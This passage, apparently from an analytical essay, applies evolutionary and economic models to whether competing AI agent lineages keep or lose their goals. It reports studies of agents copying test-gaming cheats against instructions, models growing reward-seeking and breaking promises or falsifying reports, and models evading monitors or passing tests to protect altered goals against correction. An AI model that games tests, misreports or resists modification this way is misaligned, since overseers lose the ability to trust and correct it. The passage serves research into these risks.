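*s* = (1/*t*) ln[*p*ₜ(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*ₜ))].

Suppose an improvement arises in a variable lineage that makes up 1 in 10,000 agents, and gives it an advantage of 0.10, or about 10% per generation. The improvement reaches half the population after ln(9,999)/0.10, or about 92, generations. Suppose also that in each generation, 5% of the improved agents that still have the variable policy pass to owners who keep the improvement but copy the agents faithfully. By the time half the population has the improvement, only 0.95^92, or about 0.9%, of the improved agents still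 have the variable policy that produced it.

| Link lost per generation | Average life of the link, in generations | Share of improved agents that keep the policy after 92 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Practically none |
| 5% | 20 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

With a loss of 5% per generation, the variable policy still gains at first. Improved agents that have the policy rise from 1 in 10,000 of the whole population to a peak of about 45 in 10,000. Once half the population has the improvement, its remaining advantage no longer makes up for the loss, and the policy declines.

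Copying by rivals works differently, because the variable lineage keeps all its own agents and loses only its lead. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the agents still without the improvement acquire it in each generation, whether by distillation or from a published paper. As long as the variable lineage remains rare, its share grows by a total factor of roughly

1 + *s*/*c*.

With *s* at 0.10 and *c* at 0.05, the lineage only triples, from 1 in 10,000 agents to 3 in 10,000. Even if only one in 1,000 of the remaining agents acquires the improvement each generation, the lineage ends up at about 1% of the population, so slow spread to other agents is enough to keep the lineage small if it starts early.

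The lineage's final share of the population depends on how long it keeps the improvement secret. If the secret lasts for 50 generations and 5% of the agents without the improvement then acquire it each generation, the lineage ends up with about 4% of the population. If the secret lasts for 92 generations, the lineage ends up with about 75%. Exclusive ownership has the same effect even if rivals know how the improvement works, as long as they cannot legally or practically use it. Both act like asexual reproduction because they keep the improvement within the lineage. Neither has to last forever, which fits the argument of Weinreich and colleagues about how long a modifier needs to stay linked.

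The length of a generation matters as much as the number of generations. If agents make new copies every day, 92 generations take three months, and a company might well keep a secret that long. If a generation means a newly trained model every six months, 92 generations take 46 years. Larger improvements need to be kept secret for fewer generations, since with an advantage of 0.50 the lineage reaches half the population in about 18.

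Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for large improvements in agents that copy themselves quickly and whose owners reveal little. It is least plausible for small improvements that are visible in an agent's output, since anyone who can use the agent can try to reproduce them.

### Behavior that spreads without descent

Agents that work together usually need to see one another's work, which makes imitation hard to prevent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how easily reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads in this way. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program had to fail it. The agents had instructions not to write code specially for the tests and to report any task they could not complete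 as specified.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents all ran the same model with fixed weights, and none was copied from a teammate that had cheated, so the cheat spread only through the file.

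Seeing a cheat and committing one could also be correlated because some problems make cheating more likely, so Vaid planted cheats in the file and changed one thing at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. The effect also appeared in two open models from other companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. This is evidence that a behavior can spread between unrelated lineages, which matters more for premise 5 than spread among copies of one model.

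However, the recipients differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Agents may have copied the cheat because the file showed them a method that worked, or because they took the word "accepted" to mean that cheating was allowed. Both probably contributed. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when Vaid labeled it accepted. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. The method matters most for rival AI lineages, because a competitor doesn't need permission to use a trick it can see.

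Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, it rose only to 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far a behavior spreads evidently depends on the task.

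The cheating spread easily between agents but hardly passed to their successors. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. To affect later generations, the behavior would have to enter something that outlasts a conversation, such as shared code or training data. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, so agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs.

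Such cases can overstate how much one agent influences another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, and notes that an agent would probably not have found the board without already looking for ways to cheat. Some of what looks like spread may be similar agents gathering in one place. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because the researcher chose which agents saw them.

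### Plug-and-play parts and the supply of variation

Exchanging parts also creates variation. Developers can replace many software parts, such as a memory system, tool or adapter, and leave the rest of the agent alone. Suppose an agent has ten such parts and five versions of each are available. These 50 parts can form 5^10, or about 9.8 million, different agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see several ways in which AI could evolve faster than living things. Interchangeable parts would add to that speed, because a new agent can combine useful changes from two others without a single lineage having to develop both.

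Bacteria show a similar benefit. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* compared populations with DNA exchange, a raised mutation rate, both, or neither. Those with both reached a target level of resistance to one antibiotic about 41% sooner than the next fastest group. Populations with exchange alone took a long time to start improving, apparently because they had too few useful mutations to exchange.

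This result shows that a population can benefit from mutation and exchange together. It does not show that mutators would beat normal cells within such a population, because the researchers set the mutation rate themselves. The mutator argument is about competition between lineages, where exchange reduces the advantage of a high mutation rate because a lineage can acquire useful changes that others found. A population of AI agents that exchange improvements could therefore change very quickly while selection for a high internal rate of variation grew weaker.

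Exchange can favor mutators in one way. Many of them lack a repair system that also hinders cells from incorporating DNA that differs from their own, so they can take in such DNA more easily. Townsend, Nielsen and colleagues (2003), in *Horizontal acquisition of divergent chromosomal DNA in bacteria*, calculated how much this could help a population adapt. In one example, which required three specific changes to a protein, the population adapted 3,500 times as fast with mutators present. An AI company that rewrites its agents freely may likewise be quicker to install parts that others developed. A faithful lineage can install them too, as long as someone deliberately adopts each one.

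Borrowed parts do not always speed up improvement. In the experiment by Engelmoer and colleagues, bacteria that could take up DNA adapted less under mild conditions than bacteria that could not, and about equally well under periodic antibiotic stress. In *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, Gray and Goddard (2012) found that sex increased adaptation in yeast under stressful conditions but not under mild ones. One reason may be that exchange often restores the common version of a gene. Ambur, Engelstädter and colleagues (2016) therefore ask, in *Steady at the wheel*, whether bacterial sex mainly innovates or conserves. AI developers can also use exchange conservatively, by replacing a part that has gone wrong with a standard one.

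If lineages can easily borrow each other's improvements, those that explore bear the losses from their own failures while everyone shares the gains from their successes. Faithful lineages may then depend on discoveries that competition gives nobody much reason to make. Licensing can restore some of the reward for exploring. If a company sells the use of an improvement and spends the income on running more copies of its own variable agents, the improvement still helps the policy of varying that produced it, even though rivals have it too.

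## Whether capabilities can be updated without changing goals

A faithful lineage that buys or copies an improvement still has to install it without changing its agents' goals. If premise 6 of the mutator argument is true, this is impossible, because whatever varies an agent's capabilities also varies its goals. Mutators work this way, since a cell without *mutS* can't mutate its genes for taking up sugar without also exposing the genes it needs to divide to mutation. Software doesn't have this restriction, since a developer can give an agent a faster search tool and leave everything else alone. Retraining the agent's weights is harder to confine, because a language model's goals aren't stored in a separate part of the weights.

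Nobody can yet determine an agent's goals from its weights, so researchers infer them from how it behaves in many situations. They can easily mistake one kind of change for another. An agent that starts making arithmetic mistakes has lost a skill, but one that starts hiding its mistakes may have new goals or only a bad habit. Most experiments on this question measure traits such as honesty or flattery, which are evidence about an agent's goals but don't establish what it is ultimately trying to do.

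### How many updates goals survive

Separation between capabilities and goals is a matter of degree. It depends on how much a capability update typically shifts the goals, and on how much of that shift someone catches before later copies inherit it. In the simplest case an update either alters the goals or leaves them alone. If it alters them with probability *g*, and checks catch a share *c* of the alterations, the goals survive *n* updates with probability

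(1 − *g*(1 − *c*))^*n*.

If each update has a 0.1% chance of altering an agent's goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 updates. Checks that catch 99% of the alterations raise that chance to 99%.

| Chance that an update alters goals | Survival over 1,000 updates, no checks | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
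| 10% | Practically none | 0.004% | 37% |

Making updates a tenth as likely to alter an agent's goals reduces undetected alterations as much as making the checks miss a tenth as many. An agent updated once a day goes through 1,000 updates in less than three years, and one that revises its own code after every job reaches that number much sooner.

The formula assumes that alterations arise and escape the checks independently of one another. Two tests that each catch 90% of alterations together catch 99% only if their misses are unrelated. If both miss the same 10%, perhaps because one model wrote the questions for both, the second test adds nothing and survival drops from 99% to 90%. If the training method keeps pushing goals in one direction that the tests cannot detect, the effective catch rate is zero and survival falls back to 37%, however well the tests did on the alterations their designers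 thought of.

A shared blind spot also makes lineages fail together. If 1,000 lineages each go through 1,000 updates and the test's misses are independent, about ten lineages lose their goals. Suppose instead that they all use the same training method and the same test, and that the test has a 1% chance of missing every change this method makes to goals but otherwise catches them all. Usually no lineage loses its goals, but one time in 100 about 630 do. The average loss is about six lineages, which is lower than before, but the losses happen together and no other lineage has a test that would detect them.

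Goals may also shift a little with every update. If each update moves them one unit in either direction at random, they will typically be about 32 units from the start after 1,000 updates. If every update moves them the same way, they will be 1,000 units away. A test that compares each version only with the one before, and detects only shifts of ten units or more, will miss both kinds of drift. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the steady drift after ten updates and the random drift after roughly a hundred. Agents that copy themselves faithfully can make this comparison because they can keep an exact copy of the original.

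### Ways to keep goals separate

The simplest way to protect an agent's goals is to write them down. Many agents already take their instructions from a text that the developer stores apart from the weights, so retraining doesn't alter it, and a checksum can confirm that every copy has the same text. But the model still has to interpret the text, and retraining can change how it does so. The agent's goals can therefore change even if the wording stays the same. For example, an agent that took "keep customers satisfied" to mean solving their problems may, after retraining, take it to mean telling them what they want to hear.

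Replacing an agent's tools and memory avoids retraining. An agent with a better calculator or a larger database can do more with the same weights. New tools can still reveal problems, since an agent can't misuse a bank account until it has access to one. But a new calculator doesn't change the agent's goals, and the developer can remove it. Notes in the agent's memory are riskier, because they can contain lessons about what to aim for as well as how to achieve it.

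For updates that do change the weights, developers can borrow regression testing from software engineering. After every change to a program, engineers rerun tests it has already passed to see whether they have broken anything. To test values, developers might use a fixed set of dilemmas and reject an update if the new version's answers differed too much from the original's.

An agent may itself help keep its goals fixed as its capabilities change. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most agents with goals would try to preserve them. An agent judges a proposed change by its present goals, so it has a reason to refuse one that would give its successor different goals. A bacterium can't judge its mutations this way. If Omohundro is right, capable agents will look for improvements that leave their goals unchanged, and they will get better at finding them as they get better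 at predicting what a change will do.

However, Omohundro's argument applies to agents that have fairly stable goals and some control over their own updates. A model in training usually has no such control. An agent may also fail to foresee that an update will change its goals, as a person may not foresee how a new job will change them. And an agent motivated to preserve its goals protects whatever goals it has at the time, including any that an earlier update altered by accident.

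### When narrow training has broad effects

The best-known evidence that retraining does not keep capabilities and goals separate is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples.

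*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* (2026) gives a sense of how large the effect can be.

In the *Activation Steering* experiment, researchers fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to about 41%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. The researchers then steered the model's internal activity toward honesty as it wrote. The stronger of two versions raised the honesty score to 79%, but 24% of the answers were still misaligned, which a developer who tested only for honesty would have missed.

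Very small updates can have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, even when the only change is a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter may contain about 0.05% as many numbers as the table of weights it adjusts. So storing an update in a small, separate file doesn't keep its effects small, although the developer can delete the file.

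Later work makes the effect look less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Misalignment scores can also change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and they may reflect a general loss of ability rather than misalignment.

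These results leave it very uncertain how likely each update is to alter an agent's goals. The experiments also used deliberately bad training data, whereas ordinary capability updates use data that developers believe to be good. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens when flawed examples slip in unnoticed. A company that trains a coding agent on millions of programs will probably include some insecure ones, but a small share of them may not have the same effect.

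It seems hard to teach a model a narrow skill without changing its broader behavior by adjusting the learning schedule alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules and found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. But they also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. If that holds for ordinary updates, developers could learn before training where to look for damage.

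### Traits hidden in training data

A careful reader could have seen that the training data in the emergent misalignment experiments was bad. Reading the data would not reveal subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in April 2026. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

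*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to owls, even subtly, and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. They train a control copy the same way on numbers from a model given no instruction about owls. If the student picks owls as its favorite animal more often than the control does, the numbers must have transmitted the preference. In a similar setup, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained each student on 10,000 filtered examples and asked it 50 questions about its preferences.

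The effect is common but uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it tested. When the task was to write summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related ones tend to transfer together. The same paper calls the phenomenon brittle, and a preference for whales is very different from a goal that an agent would pursue over months of work.

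For premise 6, the choice of teacher model matters most. Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. So a company that distills a rival's skills into its own agent runs the greatest risk of importing the rival's traits if both agents descend from the same open model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that removing suspicious examples may not help, because the meaning of the text doesn't carry the trait.

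The same mechanism could help a lineage stay faithful. If a company trains each new model on the output of the last one, the new model may inherit traits that nobody thought to write down, including good ones. Capabilities and goals would then be linked in a way that preserves the goals. It is unclear how long this would last. Most studies look at a single round of distillation, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the persistence of traits over many rounds as an open question.

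### Side effects of rewarding success

Developers now give models many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward can be exactly what the developer wants and still change other traits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. If each possible answer keeps the same trait score throughout, the change in the average score *T* at one training step is

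Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is an answer's trait score and *ω* is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A grader marks each answer correct or wrong without looking at the hint, and training then makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The average factor is 1.04 for answers that follow the hint and 0.96 for the rest, so the share that follow the hint rises from 50% to 52% in one step.

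Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, trained three models for each setting, and measured whether the models followed wrong suggestions.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Models that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
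|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Following the user had been an easy way to be right, and some models learned to do that instead of arithmetic. This is a form of sycophancy, and it arose even though the reward had no flaw. But the experiment is also some of the best evidence that skills and traits can vary independently. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. Even when the suggestion was right 90% of the time, one of the three models did not follow nearly every wrong suggestion. With only three models per setting, the exact proportions mean little, but a developer who trains several versions and tests each for sycophancy could keep one of the better ones.

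Developers may also be able to predict such side effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar equation, in which a behavior's future frequency depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning starts and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Measurements from the first step were enough to predict whether a given misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions. Developers could therefore foresee some of the effects of a goal update, but the equation works only for behaviors that someone has thought to measure.

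### Learning to please the grader

A more worrying side effect is that a model may start trying to satisfy the grader instead of the people it is supposed to serve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

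The researchers took checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

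| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader was believed to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader was believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The leadership's preference was the opposite of the grader's in each case, so a model that sided with the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. Both checkpoints leaned toward the grader, and the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points at the earlier checkpoint to 78 at the later one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

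Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint had simply absorbed the documents better, using documents that set authorities against one another over harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Better absorption should have strengthened the model's response to every authority. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model increased during training, but the gap between authorities changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. However, the increase in the grader's influence was small and uncertain on two of the four main tests.

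OpenAI's training run for o3 is closer to an ordinary capability update than fine-tuning on bad advice is. OpenAI was training the model to do tasks better, and in the process the model changed whose preferences it followed. This result may not generalize to other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The safety training that o3's run left out might also have reduced the effect, though Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough.

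Training for skill can favor reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues note, tracking what the grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a toy model, adds the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

As a simplified example, separate from that model, suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.1. Over 100 rounds of training in one environment, a habit that works there and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both gain a factor of about 14,000. If the 100 rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, a habit that works in only one is reinforced in ten rounds and gains a factor of 2.6. The general strategy still gains a factor of about 14,000, so even if it started out a thousand times rarer, its odds end up about five times as high. In the toy model too, enough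 variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework should make arguments like this one easier to test.

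Agents can also learn general strategies that aren't about reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. What the agents pursued there depended heavily on which features had been salient during training. If an agent always finds its reward next to a bright object, for example, it may go on seeking bright objects.

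A mutator's errors change its descendants' goals in all directions, whereas reinforcement learning may shift the goals of many lineages in the same direction. If it does, a company could copy its agents perfectly, adopt only deliberate updates and still lose the original goals, and so could every competitor that trains its agents in a similar way. This would support the conclusion that competition makes agents less faithful to their goals, but variable lineages would play no special role. The pressure would come from the demand for capable agents and from how developers train them.

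### A market that never priced accuracy

Selection among finished agents can also change traits that nobody is selecting for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The researchers did ten runs of 25 rounds for each set of market rules.

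Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average in the first round, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third condition, there were no payments, and the researchers replaced two random agents each round.

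| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge for tokens made the agents brief, as expected, but it also made them nearly useless. A typical late prompt forbade any reasoning or explanation, and the model could rarely do the arithmetic without writing out the steps. Accuracy had no price in this market, but it fell because it was tied to length. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82, and it was about as strong without selection, so the link comes from the model rather than the market.

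The variation was close to blind. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the market rules, and the agents had no feedback or memory, so they couldn't have been planning to cut corners. Selection was still strong. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. Accuracy also rose without selection, though not by a statistically significant amount, which may mean that rewriting tends to make prompts more thorough. If so, the charge for tokens also had to overcome that tendency.

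This experiment shows that accuracy and length were correlated, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure what the agents were trying to do. An agent that gives a wrong answer because its instructions forbid it to reason may be trying as hard as ever to be right. The result therefore bears on premise 6 only by analogy. If some part of an agent's goals were as closely tied to a trait that customers pay for as accuracy was to length, selection for that trait would change the goals too. One possible remedy in this experiment is for customers to check the answers and refuse to pay for wrong ones, though Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both traits. This remedy would be harder to apply to goals, because goals are much harder to check than sums.

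### Catching the shifts that happen

Some updates evidently change more than developers intend, so much depends on how well the updated models are checked. Developers increasingly use one model to audit another before release, testing it in many situations for unwanted behavior. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small auditor whose investigations scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and which almost never flagged a harmless model. But they also report that existing auditing systems largely fail against models deliberately hardened against them. Their own first attempts failed too, because the auditors were rewarded for alarming findings and learned to fabricate them. Training an auditor can go wrong in the same ways as training the model it audits.

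Reward-seeking is a blind spot in tests of values that invalidates the survival arithmetic. A model that does whatever it thinks the grader wants will give good answers on these tests, because those answers are graded too. Højmark and colleagues show cases in which a model noticed that it was being tested and therefore chose what the users preferred. More questions of the same kind would not expose reward-seeking. If every test shares this weakness, a measured catch rate of 99% may be very weak evidence that the tests catch the alterations that matter most.

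Using the checks during training can also make them worse. If a developer penalizes every cheat that a monitor detects, training favors cheats that the monitor misses, and a monitor that worked well at first may end up catching almost nothing. To try to avoid this, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confined what the model learned from detected cheats to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. In small models, this could remove even cheats that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The method tries to separate goals from skills during training, which no bacterium can do with its mutations, so the two don't need to be separate from the start.

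Another option is to examine the model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared this activity before and after models were fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The differences revealed that subject, even when the models were reading random text. Good behavior alone can't hide such traces, but they may be harder to interpret after broad training, which changes many things at once.

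So premise 6 is weakest for new tools and other parts that don't change the weights, and strongest for broad retraining, where developers haven't shown that goals stay fixed or that tests would detect a change. An undetected alteration may also become harder to correct with time, because the motive Omohundro described would lead the model to protect its altered goals. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek a grader's approval to avoid modification and protect some other objective. Such a model would pass each test in order to keep the goals the test was meant to detect, and retraining might only teach it to pass more tests. A developer who has kept an exact copy from before the alteration can go back to it, but would lose every capability the lineage has gained since.

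## Whether competition rewards a change of goals

An unnoticed change of goals matters a great deal to the agents' owner but may not affect how well the agents compete. New skills can clearly win customers, but the benefit of new goals to a variable lineage is less obvious, because an agent that can plan may be able to use the winning strategy whatever its ultimate goals are.

### Different goals, same strategy

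A trading agent raising money for cancer research and one raising money for a stamp collection have different goals, but until they spend the money, both do best by making good trades, keeping costs low and reinvesting their profits. Nobody could tell them apart by their trades. If the stamp agent's goal changed to funding cancer research, it would trade no better or worse, so selection among trading agents would neither favor nor oppose the change.

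The researcher Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument, using the example of two civilizations that spread through space with self-copying probes. One wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. Shulman argues that the first can expand almost as fast, because it can put off creating happy lives until its probes have gone as far as they can. Until then, the probes only have to carry the goal as extra data, which Shulman suggests might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the pure expanders had traveled 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before such a small difference can matter.

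The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) stated the idea in general terms in *The strategy-stealing assumption*: for any strategy that an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computers, can serve many different goals. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and here means only imitation.

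Applied to AI lineages, this strategy-adoption argument depends on five premises:

- Agents with almost any goal can make use of more resources or more copies.
- They can work out which strategy is winning and carry it out.
- Their goals permit that strategy.
- They can put off spending on their goals until the competition is over.
- People and other agents treat them the same whatever their goals are.

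If all five are true, lineages with different goals behave alike as long as they compete, and a lineage neither gains nor loses by changing its goals. Its goals can therefore still change if the change comes along with a useful skill.

### Which investors survive

Economists have studied a similar question about investors: who ends up with the wealth when people with different preferences and beliefs trade with one another for long enough? Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that under certain conditions only the traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs matter. Attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. The main conditions are that the economy does not grow without limit and that markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event.

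If the odds are the same in every period, each trader's chances of survival depend on

log *β* − *R*,

where *β* is the weight that the trader gives to the next period relative to this one, and *R* is the relative entropy between the true odds and the trader's beliefs. (Relative entropy also measured growth regret in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation.) Traders with the highest value survive, and everyone else's share of consumption shrinks toward zero. For example, a trader who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has an *R* of about 0.02. That mistake is as damaging in the long run as a *β* that is 2% too low.

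The theorem supports the strategy-adoption argument on caution, since a cautious trader and a bold one can both survive. But patience is also a preference, and less patient traders lose out. If two traders with *β*s of 0.99 and 0.98 have equally accurate beliefs, value consumption by its logarithm and start out consuming equal amounts, then after 100 periods the less patient one consumes only about 36% as much as the other. Better planning would not prevent this, because the less patient trader wants to consume early.

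The theorem can fail if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot insure themselves against every event. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which irrationally optimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Traders with accurate beliefs respond sensibly by saving less and consuming more, and they eventually disappear from the market as a result. AI agents cannot insure themselves against every event either, so the theorem is only suggestive about them.

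### What a goal costs

How much an agent loses by spending on its goals depends on how much growth it gives up and for how long. Suppose a rival reinvests everything and grows by 10% per period, while another agent gives up a fraction *a* of that growth for the sake of its goals. After *t* periods, the second agent has fallen behind by a factor of

(1.10 / (1 + 0.10(1 − *a*)))^*t*.

| Share of growth given up | Growth per period | Factor behind after 100 periods | Factor behind after 1,000 periods |
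|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 1.6 | 95 |
| 20% | 8.0% | 6.3 | 93 million |

If an agent and a rival that gives up no growth each start with half the market, the agent still has 48% after 100 periods if it gives up 1% of its growth, but only 14% if it gives up 20%. So an agent can pursue a goal for a long time if the goal slows its growth slightly, but only for a short time if it slows growth a lot. The agent that gives up 20% still grows 8% per period and becomes about 2,200 times larger over 100 periods, so falling behind hurts it mainly if both agents need the same limited supply of customers or computers.

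The rival in this example gives up nothing, but real rivals may also give something up for goals of their own. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If every agent gives up 20%, none falls behind.

The example also leaves out luck. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. These firms keep only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt them. An agent that regularly spends on its goals faces the same danger, even if its average growth is nearly as high as its rival's.

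Protecting goals also takes time and resources. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) lists ways good values might be at a disadvantage, including against agents that don't mind if their values drift and so save the resources others use to prevent it. Comparing a copy with the original file takes almost no time. Finding out whether retraining has changed an agent's goals can take much longer, and a lineage that waits for the results may release each improvement late. If the checks take 1% of its growth, it falls behind a rival that skips them by a factor of 1.1 over 100 periods. If they take 20%, it falls behind by a factor of 6.3.

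The most direct way for competition to favor lineages whose goals vary is probably by rewarding them for skipping the checks. They would gain this advantage even if their new goals were no better for growth than the old ones, but they would lose it if checks became cheap or customers insisted on them.

### When goals get in the way

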